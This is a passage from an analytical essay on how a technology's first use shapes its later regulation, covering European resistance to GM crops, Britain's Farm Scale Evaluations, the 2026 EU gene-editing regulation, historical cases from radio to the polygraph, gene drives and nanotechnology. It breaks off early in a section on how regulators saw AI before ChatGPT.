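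Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, accepted some of the blame in October 1999. He told a Greenpeace conference by video link that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded, and that others had understandably taken its confidence for arrogance. By then the damage had spread to other products. British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands, and Zeneca's purée went off sale around the same time. The purée was cheap, clearly labelled and had sold well, so its withdrawal is a fairly good example of attitude spillover.

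European governments also stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. No law required the halt, which lasted until 2004, when the European Commission authorised an insect-resistant sweetcorn for import. Exporting countries complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, according to *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle* (Aerni, 2019), an opinion article critical of European policy. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had caused undue delay, and that some member states' bans on EU-approved crops were not based on proper risk assessments.

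The ruling did not bring GM farming to Europe. Quemada counted eleven GM products ever approved for cultivation in the EU, seven of them carnations. Only one, a Bt maize, was still being grown, in Spain and Portugal. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban approved crops on grounds other than safety, which settled the dispute mostly by letting each government decide for itself.

The effects reached Africa, where six southern countries rejected American food aid during a food crisis in 2002 because it contained GM maize, although the World Food Programme had assured them it was safe. Most later accepted the maize in milled form, which farmers could not plant, but Zambia continued to refuse it. According to one explanation Quemada reports, governments feared losing European customers if GM maize got into their harvests. Critics of the aid thought the United States was using hunger to promote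 its biotechnology companies.

In 2012 Kenya banned GM food after a French laboratory reported more tumours in rats fed a herbicide-tolerant maize. The European Food Safety Authority judged the study too poor to use in assessing safety, and the journal later retracted it. The ban is the clearest case of alarm about a herbicide-tolerant crop changing an African government's policy. The food-aid refusals of 2002 had more to do with European buyers, and most American GM maize that year was insect-resistant.

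### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

Britain ran the most thorough test of what herbicide-tolerant crops do to wildlife. Conservationists worried more about the spraying than about the altered genes. Farmland birds and insects depend on the weeds that survive in fields, and a crop that tolerates glyphosate lets a farmer kill nearly all of those weeds. In 1999 the industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially in Britain until the trials had finished.

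The researchers started from the assumption that the new crops and their conventional equivalents would have the same effect on wild plants and invertebrates, and looked for evidence against it (May, Brooks and colleagues, *An introduction to the Farm-Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*). They used about 60 fields for each spring-sown crop and split every field in two. The farmer sowed one half with a conventional variety and weeded it as usual, and sowed the other with a herbicide-tolerant variety and sprayed it with the matching weedkiller. Soil, weather and the farmer's habits were therefore much the same on both sides.

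The researchers counted weeds, the seeds the weeds dropped, and insects and other small animals. They published the results for the spring crops in October 2003 and for autumn-sown oilseed rape in 2005.

| Crop | Weedkiller on the GM half | Weeds on the GM half compared with the conventional half |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Glyphosate | Between a sixth and a third of the weight of weeds and number of seeds |
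| Spring oilseed rape | Glufosinate | Between a sixth and a third of the weight of weeds and number of seeds |
| Maize | Glufosinate | 82% more weight of weeds, 87% more seeds |
| Winter oilseed rape | Glufosinate | A similar total, but fewer broad-leaved weeds and more grasses |

For beet and spring rape, the loss of weed seeds carried over into later years, with about 20 percent fewer seeds stored in the soil after the GM crop. The Scottish Crop Research Institute concluded in *GM Herbicide tolerant Crops* that growing these two crops as the companies recommended would speed up the decline of wildlife in arable fields.

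Maize gave the opposite result because of what farmers sprayed on the conventional half. Most used atrazine or related chemicals, which stay in the soil and kill weeds as they sprout. The GM maize's benefit to wildlife was therefore measured against an unusually harsh treatment, and the EU was withdrawing atrazine in the same month that the results appeared. The researchers reanalysed the fields where farmers had not used these chemicals and still found more weeds in the GM maize, but by a smaller margin.

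The evaluations therefore tested ways of killing weeds. On the day the studies were published, Walgate wrote in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that they were less about GM crops than about the herbicides used with them. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with expert comment, said the difference in beet and rape arose because weeds were absent, "and not because the crops were genetically modified".

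Much of the coverage treated this as a judgement on genetic modification. *GM crop impact trial finds threat to environment* (2003), European Sources Online's summary of a newspaper report, said that growing GM crops had proved more harmful to wildlife than conventional farming, although the same sentence listed maize among the crops tested. The campaign site GMWatch reprinted the press release under the headline *GM crops harmful to wildlife* (2003).

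The campaigners had a reasonable point, though, because farmers buy herbicide-tolerant beet in order to spray it, so the spray's effects are effects of choosing that crop. The results were good grounds for refusing GM beet and rape with those spraying regimes. But they had no bearing on a GM potato that resists blight, and they would have applied equally to a herbicide-tolerant beet bred without genetic modification.

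In March 2004 the government followed the evidence on each crop. It opposed growing the beet and rape, and approved the maize in principle, subject to conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. British farmers never grew any of the crops commercially.

Britain ran these trials only because the crops were GM. In the 1970s and 1980s, many British farmers began sowing cereals in autumn instead of spring, which removed the winter stubble where birds had fed. No rule required a trial of that change. Officials had to examine a new way of farming for harm to wildlife only when it involved a GM crop.

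### What the first crops cannot explain

In 1990, six years before the herbicide-tolerant soya arrived, an EU directive made the use of listed genetic techniques the reason for requiring consent. The soya may have affected public opinion, but it cannot have caused the EU to choose that rule.

Herbicide-tolerant crops may have helped make regulation of genetically modified (GM) food stricter. From 1997 the EU required labels on GM food if laboratories could detect the modification in the finished product. In 2003 it extended the requirement to purified oils and sugars, which are chemically identical to those from ordinary crops and differ only in how the crop was bred.

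American farmers grew the same soybeans in the same year, regulators there approved them without requiring special labels, and most consumers showed little concern. Canada, Argentina and Brazil also adopted the crops. If the first product had decided the outcome, these countries would probably have reacted more like Europe.

Romania's experience shows how much farmers' use of these crops depended on the law. Its farmers began growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1999, and by 2006 the beans covered 137,000 hectares, 68 percent of the country's soya. Farmers had to stop when Romania joined the EU in 2007, because the EU had not authorised the crop for cultivation. Within two years the area under soya fell by 70 percent.

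Europeans also had their own reasons to distrust officials. In the 1980s and early 1990s, officials in several countries let blood contaminated with HIV reach patients, and courts convicted some of those officials. In March 1996, months before the soya shipments, the British government admitted that eating beef from cattle with "mad cow" disease was probably linked to a fatal human brain disease. It had spent years assuring the public that beef was safe, so people had little reason to believe official assurances about soya.

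Americans were also suspicious, so distrust alone does not separate Europe from America. Quemada cites a 1987 American survey that asked whom people would believe if a federal agency and a national environmental group disagreed about the risk of an engineered organism. Sixty-three percent chose the environmental group and 26 percent chose the agency. But Americans had not just lived through a food scandal on that scale, and environmental groups had less influence over their politics than over Europe's.

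Farm policy was another difference. Many Europeans value small-scale farming and see intensive American agriculture as a threat to it, and cheap American imports compete with European farm products. Organic growers, whose standards forbid GM crops, had a commercial interest in keeping them out.

Some of the most alarming stories of the period did not involve weedkillers. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on British television that a GM potato had stunted rats' growth. The potato made an insecticidal protein, and nobody had applied to sell it. In 1999 a laboratory study found that pollen from Bt maize killed caterpillars of the monarch butterfly. Two years of field research found the risk to be negligible for nearly every variety, and the developer withdrew the one variety that posed a greater risk.

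The European dispute began over herbicide-tolerant soya, which gave opponents a company to attack and a plausible motive to attribute to it. But a different first product would have faced the same 1990 directive, beef scandal and farm lobby. Sales of Zeneca's purée suggest that a different product might have sold for a while, but they don't show that it could have made other GM foods acceptable.

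### Whether the purpose changes people's minds

If people rejected GM food because the first crops offered them nothing, support should be higher for uses that offer them more. Surveys support this up to a point. Lucht reports that in the 2010 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 53 percent of respondents expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to improve life over the next twenty years and 20 percent expected them to make it worse. But only 23 percent supported GM food, down from 27 percent in 2005, and 61 percent opposed it, up from 57 percent. Europeans had not turned against genetic engineering in general, which by then was also used to make insulin and other medicines.

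A 2018 Pew Research Center survey provides more direct evidence because it compared support for engineering animals for different purposes. Seventy percent of Americans thought it appropriate to engineer mosquitoes to limit the spread of disease, and 57 percent approved of growing organs in animals for human transplants. Support was 43 percent for more nutritious meat and 21 percent for aquarium fish that glow. More nutritious meat benefits consumers but still had well below the support of the medical uses, which suggests that if the first GM food had been healthier, it would have won more support than soybeans but less than insulin did.

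What people tell interviewers about GM food may also differ from what they buy. In one experiment that Lucht describes, researchers set up real roadside stalls in five European countries and offered identical fruit labelled "organic", "conventional" or "spray-free GM". At equal prices, the fruit labelled GM took around 20 percent of sales. When the researchers made it 15 percent cheaper and the organic fruit 15 percent more expensive, the GM share rose sharply in most of the countries.

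| Country | Share choosing GM fruit at the stall | Share choosing it in a questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 43% | 31% |
| Germany | 36% | 12% |
| France | 33% | – |
| Britain | 30% | – |

In Germany, three times as many people bought the discounted GM fruit as had said they would. The experiment does not show how much of this was due to the fruit being spray-free, because the GM fruit was always labelled as spray-free and no stall sold fruit from a herbicide-tolerant plant for comparison.

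A Swiss experiment comes closer to testing a trait meant for farmers. Market stalls sold bread made with organic, conventional or Bt maize, and the Bt bread made up 20 percent of sales. The "spray-free" fruit had about the same share at equal prices, though bread and fruit are not strictly comparable. Price may have mattered more than the promise of less spraying.

In both experiments most shoppers still chose something else. But a product with a fifth of the market is normally worth stocking, so supermarkets' decisions explain the absence of GM food from European shelves better than unanimous rejection by shoppers does. A shop that sells GM food risks a campaign against its whole business, while one that advertises itself as GM-free avoids that risk.

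At least among campaigners, suspicion of the first GM crops also carried over to later products intended for consumers. Golden Rice had different developers and a different purpose from those crops. Public institutions developed it to provide a source of vitamin A in poor countries. Opponents argued that it was meant to make other GM crops, and the profits from them, more acceptable. A court in the Philippines stopped its cultivation in 2024.

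### The American plant-pest rule

The use of a laboratory tool, the soil bacterium *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, triggered American regulation of engineered plants. The bacterium causes tumours in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. In the early 1980s biologists replaced the tumour genes with useful ones and let the bacterium deliver them. The Department of Agriculture already had legal power over plant pests, including *Agrobacterium*. Under the 1986 policy of using existing laws, it decided in 1987 to require permission for plants engineered with DNA from a listed pest, if there was reason to think that the new plant might itself be a pest.

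Nearly every early GM crop met this test because breeders had used *Agrobacterium* or a genetic switch from a plant virus. The test worked as a proxy for genetic modification but had little to do with what might go wrong, since a herbicide-tolerant soybean is no more of a pest than any other soybean.

The proxy failed when developers changed their methods. In 2011 the department decided it had no authority over a glyphosate-tolerant lawn grass that the company Scotts had made by firing genes into the plant on metal particles, using no pest DNA. In 2016 it reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that a university scientist had edited to brown more slowly. The rule exempted a grass that could spread and was hard to kill with the usual weedkiller, but still covered a crop with a harmless trait if it was made with *Agrobacterium*.

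A federal appeals court confirmed the limits of the rule in 2013. Farmers and environmental groups had challenged the approval of glyphosate-tolerant alfalfa, arguing that it would increase weedkiller use and spread its genes to organic fields. The court held that these were not plant-pest harms, so the Department of Agriculture could not keep regulating the alfalfa after finding that it was not a plant pest. The law that governed the plant therefore did not cover the main worry about herbicide tolerance, although the Environmental Protection Agency regulated the weedkiller.

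In 2020 the department tried to replace the trigger. Under its new rule, it exempted plants with certain small changes that conventional breeding could also produce, and judged the rest mainly by their traits. Farm and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule because the department had not adequately justified the exemptions. The older regulations came back into force, including the trigger, which is based on a gene-transfer method from the early 1980s.

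This serious attempt at reform failed, but its failure is weak evidence of lock-in. Nobody who went to court wanted to defend the plant-pest test. The plaintiffs thought the department should examine more plants and more kinds of harm, and the old rule returned because their victory removed the new one.

### Europe's reform and the two excluded traits

In 2001 Europe replaced its 1990 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment, but kept the trigger for regulation and the definition of a modified organism. The new directive exempted older techniques with a long safety record, including treating seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

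Gene editing, which makes changes at chosen places in the genome, did not exist in its current form in 2001. Whether it counted as an exempt technique came before the EU's Court of Justice through a dispute about herbicide tolerance. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and other groups wanted France to ban herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape that breeders had produced by mutation. In July 2018 the court ruled that mutation methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 fell under the directive. As a result, a plant with one deliberately edited letter of DNA needed full GM approval, even though a plant with thousands of random mutations from radiation did not.

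*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that taking a GM crop through the European approval system often costs several tens of millions of euros, which in practice restricts the market to large multinationals. Opposition to GM crops had begun partly as resistance to multinationals, and the rules it supported made it harder for anyone else to take part. This is one of the few clear cases in this history of a framing reinforcing itself, since the rules helped keep GM crops a product of multinationals.

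The European Commission proposed a reform in July 2023, and the European Parliament and Council adopted the resulting *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* on 17 June 2026. It covers plants changed by editing their DNA at chosen sites, or by inserting genes from plants that breeders could already have crossed with them. It divides these plants into two categories.

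Category 1 plants are exempt from almost all GM law once authorities have verified that they could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Each edit may replace or insert up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number. A plant may have at most three such edits in each protein-coding sequence and 20 changes for each basic set of chromosomes. Plants that exceed these limits fall into Category 2 and still need authorisation, labelling and, usually, monitoring.

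A separate annex lists two traits that bar a plant from category 1 however small the edit, which are tolerance to herbicides and production of a known insecticidal substance. These were the traits of the GM field crops launched in 1996. Under a later annex, herbicide tolerance is also the only trait that disqualifies a category 2 plant from faster assessment and other incentives.

| Plant | Treatment under the reform |
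|---|---|
| Edited within the limits, for drought tolerance | Same as a conventional plant after a check, with labelled seed |
| Edited within the limits, for herbicide tolerance | GM authorisation, labelling and monitoring |
| Bred for herbicide tolerance by older mutation methods | Exempt from GM law |
| Given a gene from an unrelated species | The existing GM rules, unchanged |

The reasons given in the regulation are about farming. Careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds and lead farmers to spray more, "regardless of the breeding technique". Glyphosate-resistant weeds in the Americas support this concern, but it applies equally to the conventional crops in the third row of the table, which the reform leaves alone. Part of the explanation may be that the bill was about new techniques, and restricting existing conventional crops would have meant a separate dispute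 with the farmers who grow them.

Parliament demanded the exclusion. The Council of the EU's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) records that the Council, which represents the member states, accepted it during negotiations, while Parliament dropped its demand for labelling category 1 foods throughout the food chain. The Council probably gave up little. Of more than 1,000 gene-editing studies in a database that Regnault-Roger and colleagues cite, only 59 concern herbicide tolerance, compared with 324 on tolerance of disease, drought and other stresses.

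According to the European Commission, the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The Commission still has to decide what evidence developers must supply to prove that a plant belongs in category 1, and campaigners want strict requirements. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, argued in September that the numerical limits alone cannot show that an edited plant is equivalent to a conventional one.

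Part of the old trigger therefore no longer applies to some plants, though the change took a long time. The 1996 crops had a narrower effect. When legislators finally had to say which traits still worried them, they named herbicide tolerance and insect resistance. The case for naming herbicide tolerance is based on thirty years of experience with weeds as well as on old suspicion.

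## Which technologies were not held to their first use, and was that planned?

Nuclear power and GM crops are the usual examples of a first use that harmed a technology for decades. They are poor evidence for a general rule because people cite them for having both a bad start and later trouble. If first uses had no lasting effect, and one technology in five met long public hostility for unrelated reasons, ten out of fifty technologies would still face hostility. A historian could probably find something alarming in the early years of most of those ten. Hardly anyone would write about the other forty, even if many had started just as badly.

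People forget a technology's first use once the technology is mainly used for something else, which makes this selection problem worse. Few people who turn on a car radio know that American radio law began with rules for ships.

Studies that compare technologies often choose their cases in a way that can't show how common an outcome is. Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing their governance as a model for AI. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) describes research by the group AI Impacts on technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue but hesitated over, including nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate). The project selected only cases that involve restraint, so it can show how restraint works but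 not how common it is.

Korzekwa had a similar difficulty judging how accidents affect opinion. Opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but Korzekwa could not tell how much it had shaped their views and how much they cited it because listeners remember it.

The six cases below can show that a technology's first framing sometimes changes, but not how often, since several are familiar because their framing changed. A fair test of how often would start from a list made without regard to outcomes, such as every technology for which Congress passed a separate statute between 1900 and 1980, and then check what each statute covered thirty years later.

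### Six technologies and their later uses

| Technology | First prominent use | First rule | Later use | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Messages between ships and shore | 1912: a licence for nearly anyone who applied | Broadcasting | Congress wrote a new law in 1927 |
| Encryption | Military and diplomatic secrets | Export licence, as for weapons | Online commerce and private messages | Control of commercial products moved to another department in 1996, and most limits went in 2000 |
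| Magnetron, a tube that makes microwaves | Wartime radar | Military secrecy | Microwave oven | Federal limit on leakage from ovens, 1971 |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | Analysing chemicals | No special rule | Hospital scanning | A new name, and approval as a medical device |
| Food irradiation | Preserving food, including army rations | 1958: the same approval as a food additive | Killing bacteria in meat and spices | More approved foods, but the same category |
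| Polygraph | Police questioning | Courts refused its results from the 1920s | Screening job applicants | Congress barred most private employers from using it in 1988 |

Radio soon outgrew its first law. After the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, Congress passed a Radio Act that gave distress calls priority and required transmitting stations to hold a licence, which the Secretary of Commerce and Labor had almost no power to refuse. The system worked while stations sent short messages and could take turns, but broadcasters, who began regular commercial service in 1920, needed a wavelength for hours at a time.

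Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, tried to assign wavelengths and hours to radio stations. One court ruled in 1923 that he could not refuse a licence, and another ruled in 1926 that he could not punish a station for leaving its assigned wavelength. The government stopped enforcing the assignments that July, and almost 200 new stations went on air before Congress passed a law in February 1927. The law created a commission that could choose among applicants according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

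The rules for ship signalling lasted only fifteen years, but the public-interest test for broadcasting, which passed to the Federal Communications Commission in 1934, still governs broadcast licences. Radio therefore supports a weaker version of the claim about first uses, that regulation is shaped by whichever use dominates when legislators write detailed rules, even if it was not the first.

Encryption took longer to change. The United States listed it with munitions, so companies needed State Department permission to export it. By the mid-1990s, companies wanted to sell goods online worldwide. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic version had about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In August 1995, a researcher in France found a 40-bit key in eight days using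 idle computers.

The government tried to keep its access to messages while allowing stronger encryption. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, for which federal agencies would hold spare keys, but companies and civil liberties groups rejected it. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting trade, and in 2000 the department dropped most of the remaining limits. Of the four technologies Vermeer compared, encryption is the only one whose governance he advises caution about copying.

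In 2015, when the old rule was no longer law, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and web servers into using the weak keys that companies had built for export in the 1990s. As with reactor designs, the technology outlasted the statute or order that produced it.

The microwave oven may never have had a bad first image to overcome. Radar had helped to win the Second World War, and Raytheon, the American company that sold the first ovens in the 1940s, called them "Radaranges". In 1968 Congress passed a law on radiation from electronic products, largely because some colour televisions had leaked X-rays. Under that law the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limited leakage from ovens to 5 milliwatts per square centimetre, measured about two inches away. Some people worried about radiation from the ovens, but ownership rose from under 1 percent of American households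 in 1971 to about a quarter in 1986.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the usual example of a technology renamed to avoid a bad association. It is based on nuclear magnetic resonance, in which a strong magnet and radio waves make atomic nuclei give off a signal, without any radioactivity. When hospitals adopted the method for scanning in the early 1980s, radiologists began leaving "nuclear" out of the name. They worried that patients would connect the word with bombs and reactors, but they also wanted to keep the machines out of nuclear medicine departments, which competed with theirs.

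Dropping "nuclear" from MRI's name probably contributed little to its success. Nuclear medicine, which puts radioactive substances into patients' bodies, kept its name and remained routine. MRI also benefited patients as plainly as X-rays did, so most would probably have accepted it under either name.

Food irradiation is the clearest example of a technology that never left its early regulatory category. It uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria, and it does not make food radioactive. In 1958 Congress, worried about untested chemicals in processed food, required companies to prove that food additives were safe before selling them. It defined additives to include sources of radiation, so companies need approval for each type of food and dose, even though irradiation adds nothing to the food. The FDA allowed irradiated wheat in 1963, poultry in 1990, red meat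 in 1997 and fresh spinach in 2008, but Congress never changed the category.

The 1958 definition may have lasted partly because nobody with much to gain tried hard to replace it. Food companies had cheaper ways to kill bacteria, such as steam and chemical washes, so few had reason to pay for petitions or lobby for a new category. Public fear of radiation cannot be the whole reason, because manufacturers use the same kind of gamma source to sterilise disposable syringes and surgical gloves, and hardly anyone objects.

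The rule that restricted the polygraph's first use, in criminal justice, did not cover a much larger one. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the modern device to John Larson, a police officer and physiology student who used it in 1921 to look for a stolen diamond among 90 women in a boarding house. Reporters named it the "lie detector", which annoyed Larson. A judge refused to admit a polygraph result at a murder trial in 1922, and the resulting test for scientific evidence limited the machine to a marginal role in criminal justice.

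Employers did not need a judge's approval to use the polygraph. A congressional research office estimated in 1983 that Americans took more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring outside the federal government. The courts had restricted the machine in trials, where its errors were easiest to challenge because a defendant has a lawyer and a job applicant usually does not. Congress did not restrict its use by employers until 1988.

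### Gene drives and the choice of a non-profit first use

None of these six technologies changed because someone had planned its first use with later uses in mind. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has tried to plan this way for gene drives, genetic elements that offspring inherit more often than the usual half of the time.

On average, each animal in a stable population leaves two surviving offspring and passes an ordinary new gene to one of them, so the gene stays rare. A gene drive built with the gene-editing tool CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent and copies itself into the cut, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. While the drive is rare, the number of carriers can roughly double each generation, even if the gene doesn't benefit the animals. A drive could reduce the populations of mosquitoes that spread malaria, or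 make them unable to carry it, and a self-propagating drive would eventually cross borders.

In *Strategies for responsible gene editing*, Esvelt (2016) argued that only governments and non-profit organisations should develop the early uses. In a 2018 article for the news site STAT, he argued specifically for non-profits and cited GM food, which had made profits for pesticide companies, as a warning. He pointed out that the share of the American public who thought GM food was safe was 51 percentage points lower than the share of scientists who did.

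Esvelt wrote that support "drops by more than 20 percent" when people learn that a company, not a non-profit, developed a technology. He attributed this to a recent study on biotechnology but did not name it, so the article's main number is hard to check. Readers cannot tell which technology the respondents were judging, how large the sample was, or whether he meant percent or percentage points. If 60 percent of people supported a project, a 20 percent drop would leave 48 percent in favour, while a 20-point drop would leave 40 percent.

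Esvelt built a further estimate on this number. He supposed that a malaria gene drive had a 50 percent chance of saving 400,000 lives a year, so a ten-year delay would mean 2 million more deaths in expectation, and anything that made agreement among African governments 1 percent less likely would mean 20,000 more. He then reminded readers of the 20 percent drop in support. But a 20 percent drop in support among survey respondents does not mean that governments are 20 percent less likely to agree, and the article gives no way to convert one into the other.

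Other work supports the idea that the developer matters. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* (Koralesky, Sirovica and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies as showing that acceptance depends on who proposes a technology, what they call it and what it is for. The review *Bioengineering microbial communities* ranks scientists as the most trusted institution, and industry and government as the least. That supports Esvelt's preference for non-profits over companies but counts against his earlier advice to include governments.

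A comparison of two mosquito companies suggests that profit was not the main problem. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* (Najjar, Normandin and colleagues, 2018), which Esvelt co-wrote, describes how both released males whose matings produce no surviving young. MosquitoMate infected its males with *Wolbachia*, a common insect bacterium, while Oxitec inserted a gene that kills the offspring before adulthood. Neither method uses a gene drive.

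| | MosquitoMate | Oxitec |
|---|---|---|
| Type of organisation | For-profit | For-profit |
| Method | Infection with a bacterium | Inserted gene |
| Trial site | Fresno area, California | Key Haven, Florida (proposed) |
| Public response | Almost no comments to regulators | More than 2,600 comments to regulators |
| Outcome by 2017 | Releases grew from thousands to millions a week | 65% of local voters opposed the trial |

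The Florida Keys' mosquito control agency, which had invited Oxitec, then ran a trial with MosquitoMate and met no outcry, so a difference in location may not explain the contrast. The mayor of South Miami, which also tested MosquitoMate's insects, said it was "a lot less controversial because nothing has been genetically modified". Two trials are a small sample, but they suggest that opposition to Oxitec was spillover from attitudes toward genetic engineering more than dislike of profit.

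Polls on genetically modified mosquitoes vary with the question. In a Purdue University survey of 964 Americans, 78 percent supported releasing them, while fewer than half accepted modified food. NC State's *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes* describes another national survey, in which more people were opposed than in favour after interviewers explained the possible risks. Together, the surveys suggest that people can judge a new use on its benefits but may stop approving of it if there is a campaign against it.

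Esvelt's laboratory also chose its own first use. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) describes a plan to give mice on two Massachusetts islands heritable immunity to Lyme disease, because ticks pick up the infection from mice and pass it to people. About 40 percent of households on Nantucket, one of the islands, had directly experienced tick-borne disease, so residents could easily see the benefit. The researchers presented several designs at meetings before starting any experiments. A clear majority of attendees wanted mice that resisted both Lyme disease and ticks. A smaller majority, judging from conversations after the meetings, preferred to use only DNA from the same species of mouse.

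That preference ruled out a CRISPR-based drive. The researchers instead planned to release large numbers of edited mice in spring, when wild mice are few, and let ordinary breeding spread the immunity. The project may therefore make people more comfortable with engineered wild animals, but its success would be weak evidence about gene drives. The islands were also unusually favourable places to ask, because their residents were highly educated and had a tradition of town meetings. In 2019 the researchers had not yet achieved a heritable edit in this species.

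Non-profit developers have had only partial success in separating gene drives from the dispute over GM crops. Target Malaria, the main project against African mosquitoes, is a non-profit consortium with money from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy. In November 2018, governments meeting under the Convention on Biological Diversity declined to adopt a moratorium but called for caution and case-by-case assessment. Esvelt's article had appeared only days earlier, too late to have had much influence on that decision. As Quemada reports, an African Union panel urged governments to support gene-drive research against malaria, but the European Parliament called for a global moratorium.

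Opponents distrusted non-profit money. Quemada quotes a campaign site that accuses the biotechnology industry and the Gates Foundation of putting pressure on African governments. *Genetically modified crops in Africa* notes that the public often sees scientists as influenced by their employers. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Should the Nonprofit Sector Cap the CRISPR Genie's Bottle* (2018) objected to Esvelt's article, arguing that non-profit status does not guarantee good intentions. In August 2025 the military government of Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria to stop work there, although the mosquitoes released so far had carried no gene drive.

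### Nanotechnology without a flagship use

Nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is the case people most often present as a success. In an article for The Conversation, the researcher Andrew Maynard and a colleague recall that people in the field feared a backlash like the one against GM crops. They had some reason to, because environmental groups disputed safety claims, extremists sent bombs to researchers, and the press discussed "gray goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny robots turn everything on Earth into copies of themselves.

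The organisers brought critics, social scientists and members of the public into discussions early on. A 2003 American law made broad participation part of the federal nanotechnology programme, and international bodies worked on standards and safety tests. Maynard, who helped lead the American government's work on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks, thinks these efforts were crucial to making the technology acceptable.

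That is a participant's judgement, and there is no similar technology without such a programme to compare nanotechnology with. Polls in the 2000s found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about it. It reached them inside sunscreens, stain-resistant trousers and computer chips, so they had no single use to fear and no single company to blame. The public might therefore have stayed calm without consultation.

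The organisers' success also did not extend to the law everywhere. Nanotechnology avoided a hostile public image in Europe, but it still got its own legal category. Under rules that the EU adopted in 2009, cosmetics makers must print "nano" after certain ingredients measuring between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Regulators had some scientific reason for this, since very small particles can behave differently from larger ones of the same substance. But because the rule is based on particle size, it can cover harmless ingredients as well as risky ones.

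### What might loosen a first framing

These cases suggest several hypotheses. The one with the clearest mechanism is that a framing changes when a large new group of users wants it to. Broadcasters and internet companies stood to make money from new rules, and their customers would notice if the old ones spoiled the service. These groups countered the interests that normally form around existing rules. Food irradiation never had such a group. But new users do not always win. Romanian farmers had to stop growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans when their country joined the EU.

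A visible failure of the old rule may also help if people can trace it to the rule. Radio listeners heard stations interfering with one another, and customers could see from the broken Netscape key how export limits had weakened their security. By contrast, outbreaks of food poisoning did not look like failures of the law on additives, and few people noticed the gap in the definition of nuclear byproduct material.

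Giving a technology a separate name seems to have less effect. Radiologists renamed their scanner, but the microwave oven sold well under a name taken from radar. The makers of irradiated food failed to get a gentler label, although Congress told the FDA in 2002 to reconsider the wording. A new name might change public attitudes, but it does not change when a law applies unless lawmakers also write a new definition.

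Moving a technology to a different regulator can change which risks officials look for, as it did when the Commerce Department took over encryption. In 2017 responsibility for Oxitec's mosquitoes moved from the FDA, which had treated the inserted gene as an animal drug, to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides. The EPA approved a trial in 2020, and Oxitec released mosquitoes in the Florida Keys in 2021. Oxitec had also developed a new strain by then, so the change of regulator may not explain the approval. Governments also tend to move a technology to a new regulator after opinion about it has shifted, in which case the move is partly a result of the new framing.

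A new regulator can also be stricter. When the National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own board, which held public meetings twice a week that autumn. The city's 1977 ordinance went further than the federal rules and required a biohazards committee and regular inspections. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Cambridge then became a leading centre of biotechnology, so the stricter local rules did not drive the industry away.

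Experts may be able to loosen a framing that they enforce themselves. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, published a paper on it. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on the subject then grew more than twentyfold within two years. Field experiments still met strong opposition, perhaps because they needed the consent of people outside the profession.

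Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, because new users, a visible failure, a new name and a new regulator can combine in sixteen ways. The conditions were also drawn from the same cases they are meant to explain. Europe's rules for gene-edited plants, which apply from July 2028, will provide a new test. The plants have a new name, "new genomic techniques", and may attract smaller developers, but they will keep the same regulators. If new users matter most, those developers should eventually press lawmakers to reopen the exclusion of herbicide-tolerant plants.

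## What did regulators take AI to be before the consumer chatbot?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, AI had been in the news for decades, and the EU had spent nineteen months negotiating a general law on it. If a first use fixed how regulators see AI, that use may have come before ChatGPT.

Chatbots were not new either. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one called ELIZA in the 1960s, and Apple put the voice assistant Siri on its phones in 2011. ChatGPT was the first chatbot that huge numbers of people used for whatever they liked, knowing it was AI, so it is probably the public's flagship use of AI. Lawmakers had other uses in mind because those had already hurt people.

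### The cases lawmakers knew

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

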